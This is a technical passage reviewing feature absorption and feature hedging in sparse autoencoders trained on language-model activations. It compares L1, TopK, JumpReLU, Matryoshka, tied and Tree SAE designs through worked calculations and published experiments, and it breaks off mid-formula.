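In HiPACE, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a parent latent replaces its children, which is the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues meant when they coined the term.

In HiPACE's synthetic data, each of K children is present independently of the others and adds its own unit of the parent direction, so one merged latent per child reconstructs every input exactly. In the earlier example with two children, the parent had strength 1 even when both were present, so the two merged latents together supplied too much of the parent direction.

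The threshold given earlier for replacing k child latents with one parent latent was λ = α²k/(k − 1), where α is the length of each child's own part. With α = 0.5 and three children present, the threshold is λ = 0.375, where both codes have a loss of 1.125. The child latents have a penalty of 3 · 0.375 and no error, while the parent latent has a penalty of 0.375 and an error of 0.75.

The close match in all 30 synthetic settings confirms this formula for the two codes it compares, but those tests involved no training. Zhang and colleagues also examined public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to assemble families such as fruits, then measured whether the decoder directions were closer to the family's shared direction or to those of its members. In families with a lower predicted threshold, the decoder directions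 were relatively closer to the shared direction. The rank correlation, controlling for family size, was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. In families not used to choose the measure, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not show these correlations.

The result supports the threshold only indirectly. TopK autoencoders have no λ, so the study could test the order of the families but not the value at which one code replaces the other. It also had to use family size in place of the number of children present. For families of four to ten members, K/(K − 1) falls only from 1.33 to 1.11. At a fixed family size, the predicted threshold depends almost entirely on how much the members' activations differ. The correlation may therefore mean that similar words lead to similar decoder directions, whether or not the code changes.

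Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different measure, which gave a correlation of +0.41, although the theory required a negative one. They traced the positive correlation to family size and developed the successful measure afterwards. In a further experiment, adding a parent direction to the model's activations made the parent category more likely in its output, but adding a child direction had the same median effect. This shows that the family's directions influence the model, but it does not separate the parent's role from the children's.

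### The patterns compared

The table shows the results for features of strength 1. Each arrow goes from the separate code's penalty to the lowest penalty found above for a code without reconstruction error.

| Pattern | Features / combinations | Expected L1 | Expected L0 | What limits merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child (parent 25%, child 5%) | 2 / 2 | 0.300 → 0.271 | 0.30 → 0.25 | Varying strengths, or a child that sometimes appears alone |
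| Three exclusive children, 5% each | 4 / 4 | 0.400 → 0.312 | 0.40 → 0.25 | The same, separately for each child |
| Five exclusive children that cover the parent | 6 / 5 | 0.500 → 0.354 | 0.50 → 0.25 | Too few latents to give every child its own |
| Two children that can appear together | 3 / 4 | 0.350 → 0.312 | 0.35 → 0.30 | The parent direction is supplied twice if both absorb it fully |
| Chain of three levels (25%, 5%, 1%) | 3 / 3 | 0.310 → 0.274 | 0.31 → 0.25 | Small savings at the rarest levels |
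| Two features always together, 5% | 2 / 1 | 0.100 → 0.071 | 0.10 → 0.05 | Strengths that vary separately |
| Two independent features, 20% each | 2 / 3 | 0.400 → 0.377 | 0.40 → 0.36 | Needs a spare latent |

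## How the kind and strength of the sparsity constraint matter

Under an L1 or L0 penalty, every active latent adds to the loss. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders instead have a budget of k active latents, with no penalty for activating latents within it. Absorption can lower these autoencoders' loss too, but only when the budget is too small for the separate code.

### Absorption without a penalty

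Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on twelve perpendicular features, all of strength 1. The parent is present on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. The other ten features occur independently, each on 15% of inputs. With k = 2, the weights showed the same clear absorption pattern as under an L1 penalty. (One caption gives k = 12, apparently a slip, since that would hardly limit a model with twelve features.)

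A merged code is sparser, they explain, so it allows better reconstruction at a given k. They do not work out the numbers, but these show how close the budget was. Per input, the two codes need the following average number of active latents:

separate code: 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 · 0.15 = 2.14

merged code: 0.16 + 0.24 + 10 · 0.15 = 1.90

The budget of 2 activations per input falls between what the merged code and the separate code need. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in a batch, so the separate code would lose 0.14 activations per input, or about one in fifteen. Each lost activation adds 1 to the squared error, so the error would average 0.14 per input. The merged code reconstructs everything. Merging therefore avoids an error of 0.14, which is far larger than the saving that was enough for full absorption in the four-feature experiment with an L1 penalty.

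The budget also gives training a gradient toward absorption, which a count of active latents alone does not. At an intermediate absorption degree δ, the parent latent's activations on joint inputs are the weakest, at 1 − δ, so BatchTopK drops them. The average error is then 0.14(1 − δ)², which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1.

### Binding and slack budgets

In BatchTopK, k is an average, so the budget can be fractional. With k = 2.2, both codes would fit. They and every code between them would reconstruct every input exactly, so the loss would not favor any of them. A budget rewards merging only when it is too small to fit both codes, whereas an L1 penalty always rewards it here.

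A looser limit does not undo a merger either. If Chanin and colleagues' experiment were repeated at k = 2.2, once starting from the separate code and once from the merged code, each run should end with roughly the code it started with. They report results for only one limit, which is slightly too tight, so they show absorption only in that case.

TopK limits the number of active latents on each input separately, so the limit can be too low for some inputs even when the average number of features is well below it. In the same data, inputs contain 2.14 features on average, but about 17% contain more than three. A TopK autoencoder with k = 3 would have to leave something out on those inputs, and merging parent and child would help whenever both were present. BatchTopK with k = 3 could use more than three latents on those inputs because simpler inputs need fewer.

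### A price for each active latent

An autoencoder with a JumpReLU encoder and an L0 penalty falls between these cases, because activating fewer latents always lowers the penalty, but the strength of their activations doesn't affect it. The merged code still has the lowest loss in a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths. However, training needs a smooth substitute for the count of active latents, which affects how strongly training favors merging.

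In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a version from Anthropic that replaces the count with tanh(cz), where z is a latent's activation and c is 4 in their language-model experiments. This is close to zero for an inactive latent and close to one for a clearly active one. For parent and child features of strength 1, the penalty on a joint input would be 2.00 at δ = 0, 1.96 at δ = 0.5, 1.76 at δ = 0.75 and 1.00 at δ = 1. Unlike under L1, most of the drop comes after δ = 0.75. At δ = 0 the slope is nearly 200 times weaker than under L1 with the same λ. The penalty would therefore do little to push an autoencoder near the separate code toward merging, even though the merged code has a much smaller penalty.

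In a toy model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the true number of active features over a wide range of λ. The shape of the penalty may explain this. Once a latent is clearly active, raising λ barely changes its activation, and turning it off lowers the loss only when λ exceeds the resulting error. The features were correlated but did not form strict hierarchies, in which a merged code could turn off the parent latent without any error, so the result does not show that JumpReLU avoids absorption.

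L1 controls the number of active latents much less reliably. In Plascencia's experiments with half of the pairs nested, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the share of active latents from 31% to 48%. A larger λ does not necessarily make the code sparser, so λ alone is a poor predictor of how strongly training will merge features.

### When the budget is below the true number of features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that setting L0 too low mixes features even without a hierarchy. In their smallest model, five features are each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 = 2 recovers all five. With L0 = 1.8, the latents for the other four features each take on a positive component of the first, even though training starts from the correct solution.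 If the correlation is negative, these latents take on a negative component instead, and if it is zero, the features do not mix.

In the model with 50 features, 11 are present on average, and an autoencoder with L0 = 11 recovers the features exactly. At L0 = 5, every latent is a mixture of features, but the mean squared error is 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features at the same L0. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would favor the one with the wrong latents. Setting L0 to 18 is harmful too, because the extra active latents allow other codes that mix features, but many latents remain correct.

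Their proof starts with two features and one active latent. In the worked example, the parent occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with the child on another 40%. This is a strict hierarchy, though they do not discuss it as one. One latent points at the child, and turning the other from the parent towards the child lowers the expected error from 0.40 to 0.154. Keeping one latent on the parent and pointing the other at the sum of the two features, as in the fully merged code, would lower the error to zero.

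That merged code works even if the encoder and decoder share their weights. When the parent and child features occur together, the merged latent's activation is 1.41 and the parent latent's is 1. A limit of one active latent therefore turns off the parent latent, without the negative child component that the encoder needs under an L1 penalty.

A second theorem covers any number of features. Suppose latent i fires on some inputs where feature j is present but latent j is left out. Turning latent i's decoder slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε, lowers the error on each such input by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. The added error elsewhere grows only with ε², so a small enough turn lowers the total error. The correct solution is therefore not a local minimum when the budget is too small.

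The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. Feature strengths are positive, so it predicts positive mixing whenever features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But the trained autoencoders showed no mixing when features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated. This is probably because the autoencoders have biases, which the theorem excludes. A bias can supply the average of whatever the budget leaves out, and what remains then depends on the correlation.

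Setting L0 too low early in training can also cause errors that persist after L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one autoencoder at L0 = 20 and another at L0 = 2, then gradually moved both to the correct value of 11. The first recovered the true features, but the second still had many mixed latents. If absorption behaves similarly, it would be safer to start with a high L0 and lower it than to start with a low one.

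### Budgets in language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, because latents have more similar directions when they share a component of the same feature. In their toy models, this average is lowest at the true L0.

They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best around that L0. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100. If 200 is about right, those autoencoders are sparse enough that merging features improves reconstruction.

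Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the estimate is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the average similarity is almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. At L0 = 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct L0. The correct L0 also depends on width. With only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average.

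### The case that large autoencoders recover both features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that parent latents disappear because an autoencoder is too narrow or its budget is too small. They expect parent and child to have separate latents when the autoencoder has enough latents and a suitable budget. They prove theorems about the best possible dictionaries and test their predictions on trained autoencoders.

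The theory assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K feature directions with positive strengths, and that the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recovered from the sum. Peng and colleagues consider any dictionary of m latents, with at most K active per input, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Their main result, which they call the recovery principle, guarantees that such a dictionary contains a latent for every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of the features it has no room for, meaning all those beyond the m most common.

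The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the nth most common feature falls as 1/n², the number of features covered grows only with the square root of the width m. Increasing the width from 512 to 131,072, a factor of 256, would increase the number of features covered by a factor of 16.

This first version excludes strict hierarchies, because it requires each feature to be absent on some share of the inputs that contain any other feature. A second theorem replaces that condition with a specific kind of hierarchy:

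- Features come in families of one parent and two children, and the same number of families is present on every input.
- A family that is present contributes its parent and exactly one child, so the parent never appears alone. Each child has at least some minimum chance of being chosen.
- Each family is sometimes absent when any other given family is present.
- The strengths of all the active features vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and no combination of strengths is too rare or too common.
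- The budget equals the true number of active features.

For every sufficiently common family, the theorem guarantees three different latents, one that is active when the parent is present and one for each of the two children. Each latent's accuracy is measured by its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The guaranteed score can be as close to 1 as desired, but a higher score requires a more common family.

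Geometry explains why the parent gets a latent. If parent and child strengths vary freely, inputs containing the first child fill part of one plane, and inputs containing the second child fill part of another. The planes meet along the parent direction. Two active latents can span one plane, and three can span both planes if one latent is shared. The shared latent has to fire on inputs containing either child, so it detects the parent.

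The theorem requires the strengths to vary. If they are fixed, each plane contains only one point, so the merged code has no error even with the right budget, and the conclusion fails.

The theorem guarantees that the right latents fire, but not that their decoder directions are right. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, the child latent's decoder could be f₂ − μf₁ for any positive μ, with the parent latent firing at a + μb. The sum is unchanged and the same latents fire. Peng and colleagues point out that absorption is the same exchange with μ negative. This requires the parent to be strong enough on every joint input to keep its latent's activation above zero. They rule out negative μ by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent by any factor. A budget leaves μ undetermined, whereas an L1 penalty discourages positive values because they increase total activation.

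### Why parents might disappear and return

The theory predicts that a parent latent lost at intermediate widths will return at larger ones. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents available to a family. With one latent, the best direction is mostly the parent with a little of each child, and it fires for the whole family. With two, each latent combines the parent with one child, and no latent detects the parent. With three, the parent and each child can have their own latent.

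If the strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared error per input containing the family is 0.22 with one latent. The error falls to 0.083 with two merged latents if only one fires at a time, and to zero with three latents if two can fire together.

Adding a third latent does not prevent merging if the budget allows the family only one active latent per input. The autoencoder could use separate latents and fire only the stronger one, but the missing feature would leave an average error of 0.167. Merged latents halve this error to 0.083. A budget that is too small can therefore favor merging at any width, even if parent and child strengths are independent.

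### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The autoencoders had 512 to 131,072 latents and learned from about 90 million vectors. The number of latents active per input, k, rose with width, from 32 for the four smallest autoencoders to 128 for the two largest.

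About 70% of the decoder directions at width 4,096 had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Both results suggest that wider autoencoders keep many general latents instead of splitting them all into more specific ones.

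The hierarchy tests used the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the best latent and activation threshold on half of the data and measured F1 on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths.

On words that start with "a", a parent latent weakens and then returns. The table gives the share of words on which the chosen "a" latent fires in Google's model, grouped by the words' first two letters.

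| Width | k | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks more like absorption than feature splitting, which is what Peng and colleagues call it. An "a" latent still exists and covers "ah" completely, but it misses most words in the three groups that have their own latents. The decoders fit this reading. The "ab" latent at width 2,048 consists of 0.85 of the "ab" direction and 0.36 of the "a" direction from width 131,072, a ratio of about 0.42. The ratios for "ap" and "as" are 0.40 and 0.46. If the largest autoencoder has found the true directions, the absorption degree is about 0.4.

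Comparing decoder directions avoids that assumption. Among the latents chosen for "a" and its two-letter groups, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. If each child latent included δ times a common parent direction and the features were otherwise perpendicular, two child latents would have a similarity of δ²/(1 + δ²). The measured similarities give δ = 0.41 and δ = 0.09, so the shared component seems to have largely disappeared at the larger width.

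Greater width may not have removed the dip in the "a" latent's F1, since k was also larger in the widest autoencoders. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 at the smaller widths too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from setting k too low. This supports their explanation in terms of sparsity, but it also means that width alone did not bring the "a" latent back.

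### Why the results conflict less than they seem to

In their largest autoencoder for Google's model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one fires mostly when the other does, such as latents for potatoes and food. Dorrell's theorem against strict nesting concerns an L1 penalty, which these autoencoders do not have, so the finding does not contradict it. The pairs also need not be strictly nested, since the criterion for containment is a lower confidence bound of 70%.

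Variation in feature strength explains most of the remaining disagreement between the two papers, even with an L1 penalty. Suppose the parent and child strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and separate latents are available for the parent and both children. If absorption adds a small amount δ of the parent's direction to each child latent's decoder, it lowers the expected L1 by about δ/2 and adds an error of δ³/12. With an L1 penalty weight of λ, the total loss is lowest near δ = √(2λ), or about 0.09 at λ = 0.005 once the next-order terms are included. The parent latent is then silent on just under 5% of the family's inputs, those where the parent is very weak compared with the child. This is enough to satisfy Dorrell's condition, but the latent still detects the parent with an F1 of about 0.98. This calculation is not from either paper.

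The next table compares the constraints for a parent with two exclusive children and three available latents.

| Constraint | Fixed strengths | Independent strengths |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Full absorption at any positive λ | Slight absorption, vanishing as λ falls |
| Budget of one latent for the family | Merging removes all error | Merging halves the error |
| Budget of two latents for the family | Separate and merged codes equally good | Separate latents for parent and children |

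The recovery theorems describe the bottom right cell, and the usual proof of absorption describes the top left. It is still unclear which case is closer to a language model. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their tests that changing width or sparsity was not enough to prevent absorption, but Peng and colleagues expect a large enough autoencoder with the right sparsity to recover both features.

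One reason for doubt is that a budget may never have room to spare in practice. Real activations contain many weak or rare features, so another latent can nearly always use a freed place in the budget to reconstruct one of them. If only the parent's strength varies, with the earlier standard deviation of 0.1, merging adds an average error of just 0.005 per joint input. Merging therefore lowers the total error whenever another latent can use the freed place to remove more than that. The strengths of parent and child would have to vary a good deal, and separately from each other, before separate latents were clearly better.

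The hierarchical theorem is also harder to apply when some children are rare, because its constant grows at least in inverse proportion to the smallest probability of a child being chosen. This hardly matters with two equally likely children, but "starts with S" has thousands of children, most of them rare. The parent would then have to be far more common before the theorem guaranteed a latent for each child.

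The tests on embedding models also use groups of at least 100 words. An "a" latent that fires on 95% of "ab" words could be missing a random 5%, or it could be missing the same few words every time because their own latents have absorbed the parent direction. To distinguish these cases, one could keep the width at 131,072, train autoencoders with k from 32 to 128 or higher, and check the "a" latent word by word. If a small budget is the cause, the exceptions should disappear as k rises, but if particular words have a nearly constant ratio of parent to child strength, some exceptions may remain at any practical k.

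## Changing the encoder or the loss to test the explanation

If absorption occurs because turning off the parent latent makes the code sparser without adding reconstruction error, it should be possible to prevent it without changing the data. We could restrict the encoder so that it cannot keep the parent latent inactive, or change the loss so that keeping it inactive adds error. Researchers have tried both, and each reduced absorption. Some mixing of parent and child features remains, and much of it has a different cause.

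### Sharing weights between encoder and decoder

In a tied autoencoder, each latent encodes and decodes with the same direction, although the biases are still free. Suppose such an autoencoder uses the merged code, with direction f₁ for the parent latent and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 for the child latent. Before the bias is added, the parent latent's value is f₁·f₁ = 1 when the parent appears alone and f₁·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 on a joint input. A bias that turns it off on one of these inputs therefore turns it off on the other too. If it fires when the parent appears alone, both latents fire on joint inputs, and the reconstruction is 2f₁ + f₂, which has a squared error of 1.

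An untied encoder avoids this by subtracting f₂ from the parent latent's encoder direction. In a tied autoencoder, the same subtraction would also change what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

Tying still permits some other exact codes. Both latents can rotate together by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, so that the parent latent points along cos θ · f₁ − sin θ · f₂ and the child latent along sin θ · f₁ + cos θ · f₂. The expected L1 is then

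(p10 + 2 · p11) cos θ + p10 sin θ

At the usual rates, the average L1 is 0.30 for the separate code, which has no rotation, and 0.35 for the code at 45 degrees, and even a small rotation raises it. If the child were present on more than about 41% of the parent's inputs, the code at 45 degrees would have the lower L1. This calculation is not from published work.

In the original four-feature experiment, the child is present on only 20% of the parent's inputs, well below that limit, and tying the weights restored all four true features. Tying also restored the true features when there were ten in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero. Tied weights leave few ways to deal with overlapping directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that a bias can compensate for the average interference a latent receives, while untying lets the encoder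 direction change separately from the decoder direction. With overlaps of one ninth, a bias large enough to prevent false activations lowers a correct activation from 1 to 0.89, for a squared error of about 0.012. Some of the error in the experiment may come from superposition itself, but the written results don't give the untied autoencoder's error on the same data for comparison.

Tying the encoder weights to the decoder blocks the merged code only if each latent's activation depends on its own reading alone. A matching pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder weights and picks latents one at a time. It takes the latent whose decoder direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. On a joint input, the merged direction has a reading of 1.41 and the parent direction has a reading of 1, so the method picks the merged latent, which leaves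 nothing for the parent latent to explain. When the parent is alone, the parent direction has the higher reading. The merged code therefore works perfectly with shared weights. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found more absorption in matching pursuit autoencoders than in TopK ones, both trained on GPT-2 small, which fits this account.

### Tied autoencoders with too few latents

Tied weights worked less well on a language model. *Broken Latents* reports that tied JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed patterns like absorption. It also reports experiments on toy models with different numbers of latents, which were run to find out why.

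Tying continued to work when there were more latents than features. Given eight latents and four independent features, the tied autoencoder used one latent per feature and left the other four latents inactive. It also recovered a parent feature and its two children when it had extra latents.

The problem first appeared with 5 latents for 20 features, the case mentioned earlier in which two child latents each contained part of their parent. When all the features were independent, the autoencoder cleanly represented the five that contributed most to the squared error. The mixing appeared when two of those five implied a weaker parent feature that had no latent. The autoencoder had no other way to represent the parent when either child was active, so including part of it in the child latents lowered the reconstruction error. Their decoders look as they would under absorption, although there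 is no parent latent to turn off.

The mixed latents were still perpendicular to one another, so a penalty on overlapping decoder directions would not have helped. The mixing did show in their activations, because a tied latent also reads the parent component it writes. Each mixed latent therefore fired strongly when its child was present and weakly when the parent appeared alone.

The post used this to design an additional loss that pushes a latent's direction away from inputs on which it fires at less than 70% of its recent maximum. This restored clean latents in the toy model. But when the parent was one of the five most important features, the loss left the autoencoder with no latent for the parent. The loss also worked poorly on language models, possibly because weak and strong activations were not clearly separated there.

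### Making the parent latent's silence costly

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, keeps separate encoder and decoder weights and changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several groups of them, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the input without the rest. For groups of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the reconstruction part of the loss is

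‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents. The last group contains all of them.

Consider a case with one parent and one child, where the inner group contains only the parent latent and the outer group contains both latents. On a joint input, the separate code's inner reconstruction is f₁, which lacks the child, so the inner squared error is 1. In the merged code, the parent latent is silent, so the inner reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. The outer reconstruction is exact in both cases. The parent latent's silence, which previously caused no error, therefore now adds 1 to the error on each joint input.

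For codes in between, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ, and the inner error is 1 + δ². If both groups also have an L1 penalty, the parent latent's activation counts twice. For small δ, absorption then changes the loss on each joint input by about

δ² − 2λδ

This loss is lowest near δ = λ. At λ = 0.005, the child latent should absorb about 0.5% of the parent direction, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder with a strict hierarchy it would absorb all of it. The merged code has a lower loss than the separate code only if λ exceeds about 0.63. These figures, again not from published work, assume that the parent latent's decoder stays at f₁.

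The penalty still favors merging here, and the encoder can still turn off the parent latent. The only change is how turning it off affects the reconstruction. Inputs with the child alone similarly limited absorption by adding an error proportional to δ², but they were rare, whereas the new error occurs on every joint input.

The nested loss helps only if some group includes the parent latent and excludes the child latent. Suppose the child has strength 5 and the parent has strength 1. At the usual rates, the average squared length of the child's contribution is 0.05 · 25 = 1.25, compared with 0.25 for the parent. If the inner group had only one latent, that latent would lower the error most by pointing in the direction of the joint input. The parent latent would then belong to the outer group, where it could be inactive on joint inputs without increasing the loss.

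### Tests on trees of features

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka loss on a toy model in which features form a tree and each can appear only if its parent does. They trained an ordinary autoencoder and a Matryoshka one, each with 20 latents for 20-dimensional inputs, and drew new group sizes for the Matryoshka one at random at every training step. Parent latents stopped firing when their child features were present in the ordinary autoencoder, but kept firing in the Matryoshka one. Each of the Matryoshka autoencoder's decoder directions also closely matched one true feature, apart from small components of others.

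Noa Nabeshima, one of that paper's two first authors, had earlier run a similar test in 30 dimensions, with strengths that varied by about 5%. The ordinary autoencoder showed absorption with a logarithmic sparsity penalty, so the absorption did not depend on the exact form of L1. The Matryoshka autoencoder matched the true features in most runs, but sometimes a latent got stuck in a bad state. Nabeshima also noted that random group sizes rarely separate latents adjacent in the order, which could allow absorption between them.

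Even in successful runs, parent latents contained a little of each child and fired slightly more strongly when a child was present. Child latents contained small negative amounts of their siblings. The same mixing appeared when every possible group contributed to every training step, so random group sizes did not cause it.

Preventing absorption should make reconstruction worse at a given L0, because the parent latent must then be active alongside the child, leaving one fewer active latent for other features. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than BatchTopK autoencoders but explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%). *SynthSAEBench* similarly found that, on synthetic data, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best among the designs it tested but had poor reconstruction.

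In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of absorption in autoencoders trained on visual data. In hard absorption, the parent latent switches off. In soft absorption, its activation falls gradually as the child's rises. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but remained susceptible to soft absorption, and the calculation above suggests one possible reason. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, and the child latent supplies δ units of the parent for each unit of the child, the parent latent fires at a − δb. The inner loss hardly penalizes a small δ, but δb can still be large enough to weaken the parent latent noticeably when b is large.

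### Merging caused by a shortage of latents

The small child components in the parent latents have an explanation that does not involve sparsity, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they studied autoencoders too narrow to give each feature its own latent. In such an autoencoder, a latent can lower the reconstruction error by including part of a correlated feature that has no latent, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "labrador".

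Their simplest case has a parent, a child and a single latent. Let the latent point along cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂, so that θ = 0 is the pure parent direction. With no sparsity penalty, the best activation is the input's projection onto this direction, and the expected squared error is

p10 sin²θ + p11 (cos θ − sin θ)²

Turning the latent towards the child adds error when the parent is alone, but a small enough turn removes more error on joint inputs, as it does when the budget is too small. Setting the slope to zero gives

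tan 2θ = 2 · p11 / p10

At the usual rates of p10 = 0.20 and p11 = 0.05, the best angle is 13 degrees. The error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, and the child component is 0.24 times as large as the parent component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder at these rates and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

The sparsity penalty has almost no influence on this result. In a plot of the loss for p10 = 0.3 and p11 = 0.1, the minimum is in the same place whether λ is 0 or 0.1. According to the formula for the loss, the minimum should move by less than a fifth of a degree. The latent already fires on every input that contains the parent, so including some of the child does not make it fire more often.

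Untying the encoder from the decoder makes no difference either, because the projection is already the best activation. This is why tied weights do not prevent hedging. Hedging gives the parent latent a different pattern of weights from the one absorption produces, as the table shows for the usual rates.

| | Full absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for parent and child | Two | One |
| Parent latent's encoder: similarity to parent, child | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.97, 0.23 |
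| Parent latent's decoder: similarity to parent, child | 1, 0 | 0.97, 0.23 |
| What merging lowers | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When the second feature was present on 20% of inputs that had the first feature and 10% of inputs that did not, the single latent included some of the second feature at λ = 0.001 but none at λ = 0.1. A stronger penalty helps here because a mixed latent would also fire when the second feature appears alone, which would increase the penalty. When the two percentages were swapped, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and raising λ did not remove it. In both cases, autoencoders with two latents recovered both features even at λ = 0.001, which confirms that having too few latents caused the hedging.

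The difference in the decoder also allows a test on language models. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Absorption would leave the old parent decoders unchanged, so they attribute the movement to hedging. On Gemma 2 2B, this movement fell as the autoencoder's width rose from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder lost the most of this new direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

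### Hedging in the inner groups

The inner groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder are narrow autoencoders, so they should hedge. *Broken Latents* tested this with a single-latent autoencoder and a parent feature with two children, each present on 40% of the parent's inputs. The latent combined all three features and excluded a fourth, independent one. Tied and untied versions gave nearly the same result.

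The outer group limits the effect. Suppose the parent latent's decoder contains ε of the child, and the inner loss has weight β relative to the outer loss. On joint inputs, the child latent can fire a little less to compensate in the outer reconstruction. When the parent is alone, nothing can remove the extra child component. If the parent latent fires equally on both inputs, the total error is lowest at

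ε = β · p11 / (β · p11 + (1 + β) · p10)

With equal weights and the usual rates, ε is 0.11, compared with 0.20 if only the inner loss mattered. This calculation, which is not from published work, accounts for the small child components in the tree experiments. Nabeshima observed that a latent whose direction includes some of the child also has a larger best activation when the child is present. Nabeshima thinks the negative sibling components arise similarly, because each child latent has to cancel the parts of the other children that the parent latent adds.

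Hedging adds a positive child component to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used β to offset one effect with the other. Their toy model had a parent present on 25% of inputs and three children, each present on 15% of those inputs. When only the inner loss acted on the parent latent, its encoder had positive child components. At β = 0 these components were negative, and at β = 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled. All these runs started from the correct solution, so they show which way the loss pushes the weights but not whether training would reach that solution from a random start.

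No single β worked for children with different frequencies. When the three children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was about β = 0.17, which left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest. The formulas predict this pattern. If we treat each child separately, ε is about 0.13 for the most common and 0.003 for the rarest. The absorption degree for small λ is about λ(1 + β)/(2β), which doesn't depend on the child's frequency. Hedging therefore dominates for common children and absorption for rare ones.

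Even a perfect balance between hedging and absorption would apply only to the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged, so the positive component from hedging remains there. At β = 0.25 with equally common children, this component should be only about 0.03, small enough for the result to look almost perfect.

### Making the child latent depend on the parent latent

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the encoder. In their Tree SAE, each latent below the top level has an assigned parent latent, and the encoder sets the latent's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. This rule directly excludes full absorption, because in the merged code the child latent is active while the parent latent is inactive.

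The rule that a child latent can fire only when its parent latent is active still allows partial absorption, because the parent only has to fire slightly. At δ = 0.99, the parent fires at 0.01 on joint inputs and the L1 penalty is 1.42, almost the same as the 1.41 of the merged code, so an L1 penalty would still favor nearly complete absorption. The Tree SAE, however, uses a TopK budget, which limits the number of active latents. Both latents count toward that limit however the parent direction is divided between them, so absorption no longer frees a place for another latent.

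Cao and colleagues combine the activation rule with a layered loss much like the Matryoshka one, in which each level must reconstruct the input together with the levels above it. They add this loss because the rule alone can pair latents that share no meaning. In one example, a parent latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", fired weakly whenever its child latent fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat".

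They analyze the layered loss using the cosine similarity of each latent's decoder direction to the true direction of the child concept, which is s for the parent latent and t for the child latent. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular, the losses for an input of strength 1 are

ordinary loss: 1 − s² − t²

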